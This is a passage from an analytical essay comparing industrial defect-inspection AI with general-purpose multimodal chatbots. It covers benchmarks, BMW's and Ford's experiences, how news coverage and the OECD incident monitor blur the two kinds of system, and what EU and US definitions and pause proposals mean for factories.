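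*RobustMAD* (2026) criticises MMAD's multiple-choice format because people on a factory floor ask open questions. The format probably raises the models' scores, since a list of four possible faults narrows what they have to look for.

### Later models and defect-trained rivals

By 2026, researchers had repeated the exercise with newer models and more datasets. *M3-AD* (2026) reports the same kind of average for small commercial models, a larger open one from the Qwen family, and RA-Monitor, a Qwen model that the researchers retrained on defects:

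| Model | Textures | Workpieces | Electronics |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-mini | 84.2% | 56.3% | 63.9% |
| GPT-5.1-nano | 83.2% | 67.7% | 61.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 81.5% | 59.0% | 56.9% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion parameters | 87.3% | 73.8% | 77.5% |
| RA-Monitor, 8 billion parameters | 88.2% | 74.7% | 77.4% |

The models found flaws in plain surfaces such as fabric fairly well. On workpieces, GPT-5.1-mini performed close to chance. *M3-AD* also found large drops in performance when a component was missing or wrongly arranged. Assembly inspectors look for faults of this sort, and a cheap rule-based camera can often catch them.

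The results in the last two rows are encouraging for general-purpose models. The larger Qwen model had no special training on defects in this study, yet it nearly matched a smaller one that had. The smaller model averaged only 63.7% before that training, so the larger model's size made up for most of its lack of special training.

Full-size commercial models have also struggled. *MMR-AD* (2026) concludes that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are "still not competent" for industrial anomaly detection. *Industrial Anomaly Detection via Defect-Grounded Reasoning in Visual Latent Space* (2026) reports averages across six defect datasets of 72.7% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 82.2% for a far smaller model trained on defects. The gap varied a great deal between datasets. On MPDD, a dataset of metal parts, the trained model scored 66.8% and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 65.9%, and neither score would be good enough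 for a car plant.

Training a model to describe defects can make it worse at finding them, so a fluent description is poor evidence that a model can find defects reliably. *InspectorGPT* (2026) reports that a model called JUDO scored 20 points higher than the general model it was built from at describing defects, but scored 64.5% at deciding whether a defect was present, compared with the general model's 70.5%. The paper's own model, InspectorGPT, scored 73.9% on that decision.

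General-purpose models have a clearer advantage when the type of damage is new. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2025), researchers trained a small detector on 3,000 pictures of wind turbine blades with two labels, damage and dirt. It did well on the category it had learned but detected almost nothing outside it. The paper proposes instead a vision-language model that looks up reference material and needs no training on blades. *Can Large Multimodal Models Inspect Buildings?* (2026) describes large models as competitive with specialised networks at outlining damage to buildings, although they sometimes drew coloured textures when asked for a plain outline.

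All the models in these factory trials are older than GPT-6 Astra, so the results may understate what the newest models can do. *3D-DefectBench* (2026) included GPT-6 Astra in a spot check, but the flaws were in computer-generated 3D objects, and the check did not compare the model's judgments with those of experts. In the main test, the best agreement with experts was about 0.30 for shape and 0.41 for surface texture, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

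### Easy questions and unreliable sight

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests current models on 544 questions that most people would find easy and that need no knowledge of manufacturing. For one question, the model gets a picture of a group of coffee mugs and has to count the ones at the front with no steam rising from them. This is quite close to an assembly check, because the model has to look at each item in turn and notice what is missing.

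*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of questions right on a single try. When a model had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of a question, the five averaged 85.8%, and the best, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Repetition alone explains some of that drop, because a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, will get four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. But factories also repeat checks many times, and in a plant that builds 1,400 cars a day, 97% accuracy on one check per car means 42 wrong answers a day.

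Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues contrast such failures with successes in advanced mathematics, including AI-assisted, formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the flow of fluids. Mathematical ability evidently doesn't guarantee reliable visual perception, so a carmaker can't infer from a model's proofs whether it will notice a missing plug.

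The 73% also depends on how the researchers chose the exam questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, and a different mix of questions would give a different share. The figure shows where strong models still fail, but it is not an error rate for ordinary pictures. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in models.

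*M3-AD* argues that models miss defects mainly because they fail to check and correct their first judgments, and less because they fail to see them. Its results give this limited support. Training the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on worked examples of defects raised its average from 63.7% to 74.7%, and examples of self-correction raised it only another 3.6 points. Versions of Qwen designed to reason at length before answering did no better than the standard ones, and the smallest did much worse.

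Current models outperform people on some visual tasks. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 85.6% of questions that required judging whether objects were within a given distance, while people correctly answered 71.3%. The people and models were given different subsets of the questions, so the gap is approximate. People find it hard to judge centimetres from a photograph, and a model that does it well could still miss a hairline scratch.

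### Speed, cost and repeatability

A small inspection network needs little computing. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026) tested detectors for edge devices, which are small computers beside the production line. A shrunken version of one detector, Dinomaly, took 3.4 billion arithmetic operations per picture and 42 megabytes of memory. A larger version took 20 times as many operations but raised the F1 score only from 0.88 to 0.90.

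A language model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token. A model with 7 billion parameters, which is small for a chatbot, would therefore need about 8 trillion operations to read 576 image tokens, about 2,400 times as many as the shrunken detector. Storing its parameters at two bytes each takes 14 gigabytes.

Whether a chatbot model is fast and cheap enough for inspection depends on the number of pictures. Alzarooni and colleagues mention circuit board assembly, where a component can pass under the camera and go into place in less than ten seconds. Suppose a multimodal model takes two seconds to reply and costs a tenth of a cent per picture. It could check one connector on each car in time, and 1,400 cars would cost $1.40. Porsche takes 100,000 pictures of each painted body. Checking them one after another would take the model more than two days and cost $100 per car.

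Many chatbot models run on their developer's computers. *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language Models for Understanding Current Damage and Scoring Priority* (2026) lists dependence on the provider, delays and data privacy among the obstacles to using GPT-4V for infrastructure. A carmaker could avoid the dependence by running an open model such as Qwen on its own computers, but it would have to buy and maintain them.

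Chatbots give less repeatable results than small networks. Once engineers have fixed its weights and threshold, a small network gives essentially the same score whenever it receives the same picture. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so two replies to the same picture can differ. The wording of the request can also change the result. *RealityBench* (2026) tested whether models could check physical work from video frames, for example by noticing a missing bolt. When the researchers stopped asking for an overall verdict, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite reported about half as many defects in all three settings. It also reported fewer when they asked for the verdict last.

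Rewording a request to a general-purpose model can change how many defects it reports, much as moving a detection threshold would, but nobody knows in advance by how much. If a new wording halves the number of reported defects, the model could be raising fewer false alarms, missing more defects, or both. A plant would have to fix the exact wording and test it on known good and bad parts, then test again whenever the provider replaced the model.

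Choosing a threshold deliberately also requires a continuous score, and *InspectorGPT* notes that chat-style models produce text and boxes instead. *Beyond CLIP* (2026) tests a possible remedy on five manufacturing cases. Its "decision models" take a picture and a written description of the inspection criteria, then assign a probability to each permitted answer, such as "nominal" or "defective". An engineer could set a threshold on that probability, as with a small network.

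### Choosing what to check at BMW

BMW Group's *Artificial intelligence as a quality booster* describes GenAI4Q, a pilot project with the Munich startup Datagon AI that uses AI in final inspection at BMW's Regensburg plant without relying on machine vision. The software uses the car's model and equipment, along with live production data, to create a separate inspection list for each of the roughly 1,400 cars the plant builds a day. It arranges the checks in order in a smartphone app. Inspectors can dictate their findings, which the software transcribes into standard codes.

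Trained staff still inspect every car before it leaves the plant, while the AI sets the priorities, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *BMW Regensburg deploys GenAI to reinvent quality checks*. A car comes off the line every 57 seconds and hardly any two are alike, so one standard checklist would waste time on some cars and miss likely faults on others.

A better list of points to check can raise the number of faults found even if inspectors get no better at noticing them. Suppose a car has 200 points that could be wrong and an inspector has time to check 50. If the inspector picks them at random and notices 80% of the faults at those points, the inspection finds 20% of all faults. If the software picks 50 points where 60% of the faults occur, the inspection finds 48%. BMW Group publishes no such figures, so the real gain is unknown.

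The weakness of this approach is that the software may learn from its own choices. If it drops a point from the lists, nobody records faults there, and the point will look trouble-free in the data. Unchecked parts create the same problem, and adding a few random checks to each list would help. If GenAI4Q succeeded, it would show that the software predicts well where faults occur, but not whether any model can recognise a fault in a picture.

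### Large image models inside inspection systems

Engineers can also take the image encoder out of a general-purpose model, or use one that its developers trained separately, and build an inspection system around it. Bosch did this on a small scale when it reused filters trained on everyday photographs. Newer encoders are trained on far more images. CLIP's developers trained it on 400 million captioned pictures to produce similar lists of numbers for a picture and its caption. An engineer can use CLIP to check whether a new picture is closer to the phrase "a sound weld" or "a cracked weld", without training it on any welds.

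*Augmenting Visual Anomaly Detection with Automated Interpretability* (2026) describes PatchCore using DINOv3, a large pretrained image model, with all its filters left unchanged. The area under the ROC curve was 98.6% on MVTec AD but only 64.4% on MVTec AD 2, about the same as INP-Former's 63.4%. When the researchers artificially degraded the images, the scores fell to 93.1% and 61.8%. A broadly trained encoder doesn't remove the difficulty of the newer dataset. *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* found 19 anomaly detectors less stable on real manufactured parts than published benchmark scores suggest.

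Some hybrids add a language model after the detector. *SemiFA* classifies semiconductor faults with an image encoder and writes the reports with LLaVA. This uses each component for a task that suits it, but a correct detection can still lead to a bad report. *A Hybrid Vision-Language Architecture* warns that fluent reports can contain wrong maintenance codes and refer to procedures that don't exist.

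Letting the language model make the final decision is riskier. Jiang and colleagues showed a large open model the areas that PatchCore had marked as suspicious. The model's accuracy at deciding whether there was a defect fell by 4 to 13 points, depending on the style of marking, partly because PatchCore marks something even on good parts. When they instead described the true defect's position and size in words, accuracy rose from 63.8% to 88.7%, which still left the model wrong about one time in nine. *ADClaw*, which lets a model call on several pretrained tools, was more successful, leading on seven of eight measures of detecting whether a picture contains an anomaly.

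Hybrid systems make it hard to define a narrow system by how developers trained its parts, because the same encoder, such as DINOv3, could be used in both a chatbot and a weld inspection station. The finished systems still differ in what they accept and produce. A station that combines PatchCore with DINOv3 takes a picture and returns a score. A multimodal model can take a new question without being rebuilt, but its accuracy may vary from question to question.

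Test results apply to the whole system that was tested. The 98.6% on MVTec AD depends on DINOv3, PatchCore, the stored pictures of good parts and the products in the test, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot with the same encoder. A carmaker could also use a multimodal model as a narrow system by giving it one fixed question about one connector under one camera. The model's broad training might shorten setup, but it wouldn't shorten testing on defective connectors.

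## How news and policy debate mix inspection cameras with chatbots

Journalists and politicians often treat a test result that applies to only one system as a fact about AI as a whole. News reports about Ford in June 2026 are a good example. Most of them drew on the same press call, so readers can compare the headlines with the executives' words.

### Which tools fell short at Ford

Ford held the call on 24 June, the day before J.D. Power published the quality ranking that Ford topped. According to TTNews' *Ford Has Been Rehiring Quality Inspectors as AI Falls Short*, the company had hired 350 veteran engineers over three years, including many former employees and others from suppliers. Their job was to train younger staff and reprogram AI tools that weren't working well enough.

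Charles Poon, Ford's vice president of vehicle hardware engineering, said the company had mistakenly expected a high-quality product from "just introducing artificial intelligence and ingesting the design requirements that we had". Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Neither named a product, so readers must infer from context which tools they meant.

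Most of the context points to vehicle design. Poon's department designs vehicle hardware, and he spoke of design requirements. According to Ford's announcement, about 300 of the veterans work in vehicle engineering, where they run weekly reviews to find weak points before the blueprints reach a factory. The announcement doesn't mention AI falling short.

Automated testing tools may also have been involved. The Verge's report, *Ford had to hire back former engineers to fix mistakes*, refers to automated systems in both "production and design". Carscoops' *Ford Asked AI To Build Better Cars, Then Rehired Humans* (2026) repeats what Poon told The Verge about automated tests of vehicle software and adds that Ford set up a 40-person software quality team.

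The evidence that the executives meant cameras is weak. Galhotra's phrase "automated quality systems" is broad enough to include them, but no executive mentioned a camera in published remarks about AI falling short. Ford was praising its cameras at the time, and a company representative told Rogelberg that the phone-based system acts "like an extra set of highly precise eyes". The veterans' main task also doesn't overlap with a camera's. Engineers review drawings, where they may notice that a connector will be hard to reach, while cameras check whether workers on the line have pushed the connector in.

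So the executives were probably talking mainly about design tools, and perhaps some testing tools. Software that "ingests" requirements could be a language model, a rule-checking program, or something else. Unless Ford identifies the software, the episode is poor evidence about either chatbots or cameras.

### What the headlines added

Several outlets reported that Ford had fired engineers to make way for AI, in articles such as *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back* (Bradley, 2026) and *Ford hires human engineers after AI layoffs* (Ziegler, 2026). Poon, however, said that experienced people had left before anyone captured their knowledge for the AI systems. Moore (2026), in *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers to Improve AI, Vehicle Quality*, writes that they "retired or left".

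Some of the engineers may not have left by choice. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers* (2026) describes Poon as vague about why they left and notes that Ford has cut roughly 5,300 salaried jobs since 2020. But a company can cut jobs to save money and also buy AI tools, and none of these reports quotes anyone at Ford linking the job cuts to AI.

"Rehired 350" is also doubtful. *Ford Brings Back Veteran Engineers After AI Falls Short* includes a later statement from Ford to Rosenholtz that it had added the specialists "through internal promotions or new talent". Any who were promoted already worked at Ford, so they were not rehired. Rosenholtz changed the headline after receiving the statement, but the article still suggests that Ford may have let people go in favour of AI. None of the reports gives the number of former employees among the 350.

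Other coverage called the engineers inspectors. TTNews used "quality inspectors" in its headline about Ford's rehiring but described engineers in the article. Tom's Guide did the reverse in *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*, which refers to "veteran quality inspectors" in the text. This could easily mislead readers about the technology, because someone who pictures an inspector beside an assembly line will probably assume the AI used cameras.

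CBT News' *Ford rehires veteran engineers after AI quality push falls short* makes that claim outright. It reports that Ford's 900 AI cameras "missed defects that experienced engineers caught", but gives no supporting example, number or quotation. Ford's cameras certainly miss some defects, as all inspection systems do. But comparing them with engineers would require both to inspect the same parts, and nobody has reported such a test.

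A small error in a quotation can change the story. Carscoops quotes Poon as speaking of "adjusting" the design requirements, where other outlets have "ingesting". "Adjusting" makes it seem that Ford changed what it required of its cars, whereas "ingesting" means that it fed existing documents to a machine and expected too much from the result.

### One press call, two labels

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that collects news reports of harm from AI. Software sorts the reports and writes a reason for each decision. It labels a report "AI incident" when an AI system has led to harm, and "complementary information" when the report gives background, such as a company's response to a problem. The monitor's page on this episode, *Ford Rehires Veteran Engineers After AI Quality Control Failures Lead to Recalls*, lists 11 reports, seven labelled as incidents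 and four as complementary information.

| Report | Label | The software's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomberg | Complementary information | The tools disappointed Ford but harmed nobody |
| Bloomberg Law | AI incident | The tools' poor performance led to financial losses |
| Business Insider | Complementary information | Ford's AI cameras were part of a successful strategy |
| Inc. | AI incident | AI mistakes damaged the quality of vehicles |
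| Gadget Review | AI incident | Recalls, and fatal crashes involving driver assistance |

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm, since the software treated Ford's financial losses as harm in one case and ignored them in another. The rest is about cause. If an engineer designs a weak bracket and a design-checking tool fails to flag it, the engineer caused the flaw. The tool is partly to blame for the flaw reaching customers only if Ford removed a human reviewer who would have found it. The press call didn't establish whether that happened with any particular defect.

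The monitor's summary of the whole episode is less cautious than its four "complementary" labels. It attributes 94 recalls and some safety incidents to AI-driven quality control, and it classifies the AI's task as "event/anomaly detection", which is what an inspection camera does. Neither the summary nor the reasons given for the labels link any particular recall to a particular AI tool. The report of crashes comes from Gadget Review's story, which also discusses BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. The monitor's record therefore combines design software, defect detection and assisted driving.

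The page carries a warning that it doesn't represent the OECD's official views, and it marks the labels as AI-generated. Still, anyone who used the monitor to count failures of AI inspection would find one here that Ford's executives never described. The seven labels also aren't seven separate pieces of evidence, because the reports are based largely on the same few remarks.

### From phone cameras to corporate chatbots

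When a report calls several technologies AI, it can move from one to another without marking the change. Rogelberg describes Ford's phone cameras checking hoses and electrical connections, and a few paragraphs later cites a 2025 MIT study in which only 5% of companies saw a meaningful return from generative AI pilots. Generative AI produces text, pictures or computer code, whereas Ford's phones return a pass or a fail. The article calls the study "contested", but even if its figures are correct, the study didn't measure systems like Ford's.

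Boing Boing's *Ford rehires hundreds of "graybeard" engineers after AI shortcomings* (2026) follows Ford's story with the same MIT study and then adds Klarna, a Swedish payments company whose chief executive claimed that AI could do every human job and later resumed hiring people. Companies can learn from both cases to keep experienced staff until they have tested the replacement. But Klarna's AI was a chatbot that answered customers' questions, so its trouble with customer service is not evidence of whether a camera can see a loose connector.

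Favourable stories can mislead in the same way. *'It can outthink me'* (Hsu, 2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, covers AI at GE Appliances. Its picture shows a cooker plant in Georgia, and the caption mentions camera systems trained to detect errors. A reader who saw only the headline and the caption could easily conclude that the cameras outthink people.

### "AI beats inspectors, so AI is nearing human ability"

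This argument usually appears in a shortened form. Written out, it needs a middle step:

1. AI cameras find more defects than human inspectors do.
2. A system that outperforms people at a skilled job is close to human ability in general.
3. Therefore AI is nearing human ability.

The claim about cameras has less support than sales pages suggest. Published tests of people and cameras on the same car parts are very hard to find, and the popular "90%" figure began as a consultancy's estimate of what was feasible. But even if every camera in every plant beat every inspector, the argument would still fail at the middle step.

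Machines have long outperformed people at skilled work without having general ability. Ford's 2013 paint scanners could find dirt almost too small for people to see, and the published account of them does not mention a trained network. Many narrow successes also do not amount to general ability. If a carmaker had 1,000 stations, each with its own network that outperformed a person, it would have 1,000 superhuman systems, but none could do another station's job without new training.

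A low inspection score also doesn't show that a model lacks broad ability. In one benchmark of factory images, GPT-5-mini identified products more reliably than human experts but was far worse than them at deciding whether a product had a defect.

AI may be nearing human ability, or have passed it in many fields, but the evidence for this has to come from testing general-purpose models on a wide range of tasks. Better crack detection at a press shop would not strengthen or weaken that evidence.

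### "Ford's AI fell short, so AI is overrated"

The pessimistic argument has more steps:

1. Ford's AI tools didn't deliver the quality that Ford expected.
2. The cause was a weakness in the tools, and not the way Ford used them.
3. Those tools are typical of AI.
4. Therefore AI is overrated.

Ford's executives admitted the disappointing results themselves and had little reason to invent them, but the cause is less certain. Poon said AI is "only as good as the information you use to train it", and according to The Next Web, he doesn't think the AI was fundamentally broken. On this account, Ford gave the tools poor information, an explanation that suits the company because it chose the tools and still uses them. Outsiders can't check this without knowing how the tools performed before and after the veterans improved the training data.

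The argument fails when it treats Ford's tools as typical of AI. Nobody outside Ford knows what they were, and a disappointing design checker is no evidence of how well a paint scanner or the latest chatbot works. Ford, for example, was adding inspection cameras during the same three years that it was hiring people to repair its other AI tools.

Ford overrated one set of tools because it assumed that written requirements contained most of what its engineers knew. An engineer may know that a certain clip works loose in cold weather but never have written it down. Other companies could make Ford's mistake with any software that learns from records.

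Ford's recovery is weak evidence too, because the veteran engineers' share of the improvement is as hard to isolate as the cameras'. CBT News writes that hiring the veterans "worked", citing Ford's rise from tenth among mainstream brands in 2025 to first in 2026.

### What cameras and chatbots have in common

A defender of either argument could reply that inspection networks and chatbots both use deep learning, meaning many-layered neural networks trained on examples, and that both can replace human work. A result for one might then be a reasonable, if rough, guide to the other.

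The shared technique explains some shared weaknesses. Poon's remark about training information would apply to both Bosch's needle inspection and a chatbot. Both can fail when conditions differ from those in training, and both can give wrong answers that look reliable, because the inspection system attaches a high score or the chatbot uses a confident tone. Someone who has learned about these faults in factory cameras will know some useful questions to ask about a chatbot.

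Progress can also pass between inspection systems and chatbots. Engineers already build inspection systems around large image models that others trained on general pictures, so some inspection systems will probably improve if those models do. But the size of the benefit varies. For example, PatchCore with DINOv3 did far worse on a newer set of factory images than on an old one. A result that changes that much when only the products and pictures change can't be expected to hold for a system with a different task.

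The point about jobs is stronger, because a worker can lose a job to a machine with no general ability. Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers union, argued in June 2026 that workers should share the gains from automation, according to Rogelberg. His argument applies whichever kind of AI produces the gains. If 40 inspectors spent 70% of their time searching for flaws, the share Ford once reported for its paint operators, a camera that took over all the searching would remove the work of 28 people.

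The kind of system does affect how fast such losses could spread. Ford estimates that it takes two weeks to set up one of its phone stations in China. At that rate, a single team would need about 38 years to set up 1,000 stations, so a company needs many teams and must introduce the system station by station. A developer can release a new general-purpose model to office workers in thousands of companies on the same day, although those companies still have to learn to use it.

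Confusing inspection cameras with chatbots also affects the debate over whose jobs are at risk. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, has predicted that AI will replace half of all white-collar workers in the US. The Next Web writes that Ford's trouble "complicates" the forecast. It does so slightly, because engineers are white-collar workers and Ford found that it needed more of the experienced ones, but a three-year shortage at one company can't rule out Farley's prediction. Rosenholtz draws nearly the opposite lesson, describing the veterans as training their own replacements. Results from inspection cameras have little bearing on this dispute, because the workers the cameras replace are mostly on the factory floor.

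### Why one word covers so much

The term "AI" has always covered more than one technique. Researchers have used it for logic programs, chess programs, speech recognition and neural networks. A journalist who applies it to both a crack detector and a chatbot is using the word correctly, but a reader who assumes that a fact about one of these systems holds for the others is making a mistake.

Companies have a commercial reason to use the term "AI" broadly. For *The State of AI* (2019), the London investment firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European start-ups classed as AI companies and found evidence that AI was important to the product at only 1,580 of them. Others had often applied the label, and the companies had little reason to correct it because AI start-ups attracted more investment.

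Coverage of Ford is a small example of how the AI label spreads. Ford said it tests vehicle software with hundreds of thousands of "automated" scenarios, while Carscoops and The Next Web reported more than 100,000 "AI-powered" tests. Both descriptions could be right, but automated tests don't necessarily use AI. Poon said the tests are valuable because Ford can quickly repeat them after a late change, which is an advantage of automation.

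Surveys suggest that many people don't recognise the less conspicuous kinds of AI. *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 11,004 US adults six multiple-choice questions about everyday uses of AI. Only 30% answered all six correctly. About two-thirds knew that a chatbot answering customers' questions uses AI, but only about half knew that an email service uses it to filter out spam. A spam filter is more like an inspection camera than a chatbot is, because it uses a threshold to sort items into good and bad.

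Pew ran that survey in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release and mostly before the chatbot boom. Gallup found a similar gap two years later. *Americans Use AI in Everyday Products Without Realizing It* (2025) reports that 99% of US adults had used at least one of six common products with AI features, including weather and navigation apps, in the past week, but 64% didn't realise they had used AI.

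Neither survey included a question about what people picture when they hear "AI", but it is fairly safe to infer that most would think of a chatbot today. People talk with chatbots that are labeled as AI, and very few people outside a factory have seen an inspection camera at work.

The confusion matters for opinion polls because people's views of AI depend on what it is used for. For *How do people feel about AI?* (2023), the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed about 4,000 British adults on 17 specific uses. Nearly nine in ten saw benefits in using AI to detect cancer, while roughly seven in ten were worried about driverless cars. A single question about "AI" would have averaged these views, and a politician couldn't tell from the answer whether voters wanted rules for factory cameras.

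### Legal definitions in Europe and a new name in Washington

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems separately from general-purpose models. An AI system is, roughly, a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions, which includes a neural network that inspects cars for defects. The Act's introductory notes exclude systems that only carry out rules written by people, so the Act probably doesn't cover a camera system that checks for underbody plugs using measurements programmed by hand.

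To count as general-purpose under the EU's AI Act, a model must display "significant generality" and competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines add a rough test: the model should have taken more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and be able to generate text, speech, pictures or video. Developers of such models must document how they trained them, among other duties. Above 10²⁵ operations, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" and adds further duties, including safety evaluations.

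An inspection network comes nowhere near these figures. Suppose it needs 10 billion operations to process one picture and three times as many when it is also learning from the picture. Training on 10,000 pictures, 100 times each, takes:

3 × 10¹⁰ × 10⁴ × 10² = 3 × 10¹⁶ operations

That is about one three-millionth of the Commission's lower figure. A station built on a large pretrained image model would involve far more computing, but it would still produce a score rather than text or pictures.

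The Act separates cameras from chatbots and regulates narrow systems mainly by how they are used. Its list of high-risk uses includes hiring workers and monitoring or evaluating them. Using a camera to check whether a connector is seated isn't on the list. But if the carmaker used the same pictures to rate the person who fitted the connector, the system could become high-risk, even with no change to its network.

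An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed US federal agencies to use a single name for AI, "Super Intelligence", according to *What's In A Name?* by the law firm Arnold & Porter (November 2026). The order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, so the new name by itself does not change a factory's duties.

In ordinary technical use, superintelligence means only a mind that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. The injector-needle network is nowhere near that. But it decides whether a needle is bent, so it fits the definition of AI that Congress adopted in 2020, which covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals set by people. An agency that followed the order to the letter would therefore describe the network as Super Intelligence.

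Renaming AI "Super Intelligence" could also distort official statistics. In the Census Bureau's survey of factories, 22.8% used some AI in 2021. If the Bureau asked about "Super Intelligence" in a future survey, many managers with inspection cameras would presumably answer no, and the reported share might fall even as the number of cameras rose. If the Bureau changed only the table's heading, readers might think that over a fifth of American factories used superhuman machines.

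Experiments support the concern about names. In *"Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!"*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) described decision-making systems to people under different names. The name affected how complex people thought a system was and how they judged it, including how much they trusted it. The experiments didn't include "Super Intelligence", which is a stronger claim than any of the names in the title.

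### Whether a slowdown would reach the factory

Proposals to slow AI are mostly about the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The best-known early one, the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called for laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter stated that this did not mean a pause on AI development in general, so a carmaker could have signed it and continued training crack detectors.

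The proposals of 2026 are also limited in scope. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asks the US government to support an international effort on ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development (using AI to build better AI). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that would require frontier laboratories to assess risks and accept outside testing, and would let the government block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause, but his plan includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one.

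None of these measures would stop a factory from training, installing or running an inspection network. However, a plant that planned to use the next multimodal model for inspection might receive it a few months late, and a slowdown could delay new image models that suppliers hoped to reuse. Even a 90-day delay would be shorter than the four months that Ford gives for setting up one conventional inspection system. Stations already in use would keep working because they don't need a newer model.

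Loose drafting would endanger factories more than the proposals themselves would. A law covering "AI that outperforms humans" would include a good paint scanner and might miss a powerful chatbot that is bad at spotting scratches. A threshold based on training computation or on the range of tasks a model can do would not cover the scanner.

The name a government chooses could cause the same trouble. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Its supporters mean systems that could outperform people at essentially all mental work. Under the vocabulary that US agencies now have to use, the proposed ban could also apply to a phone that checks hose connections in Dearborn.
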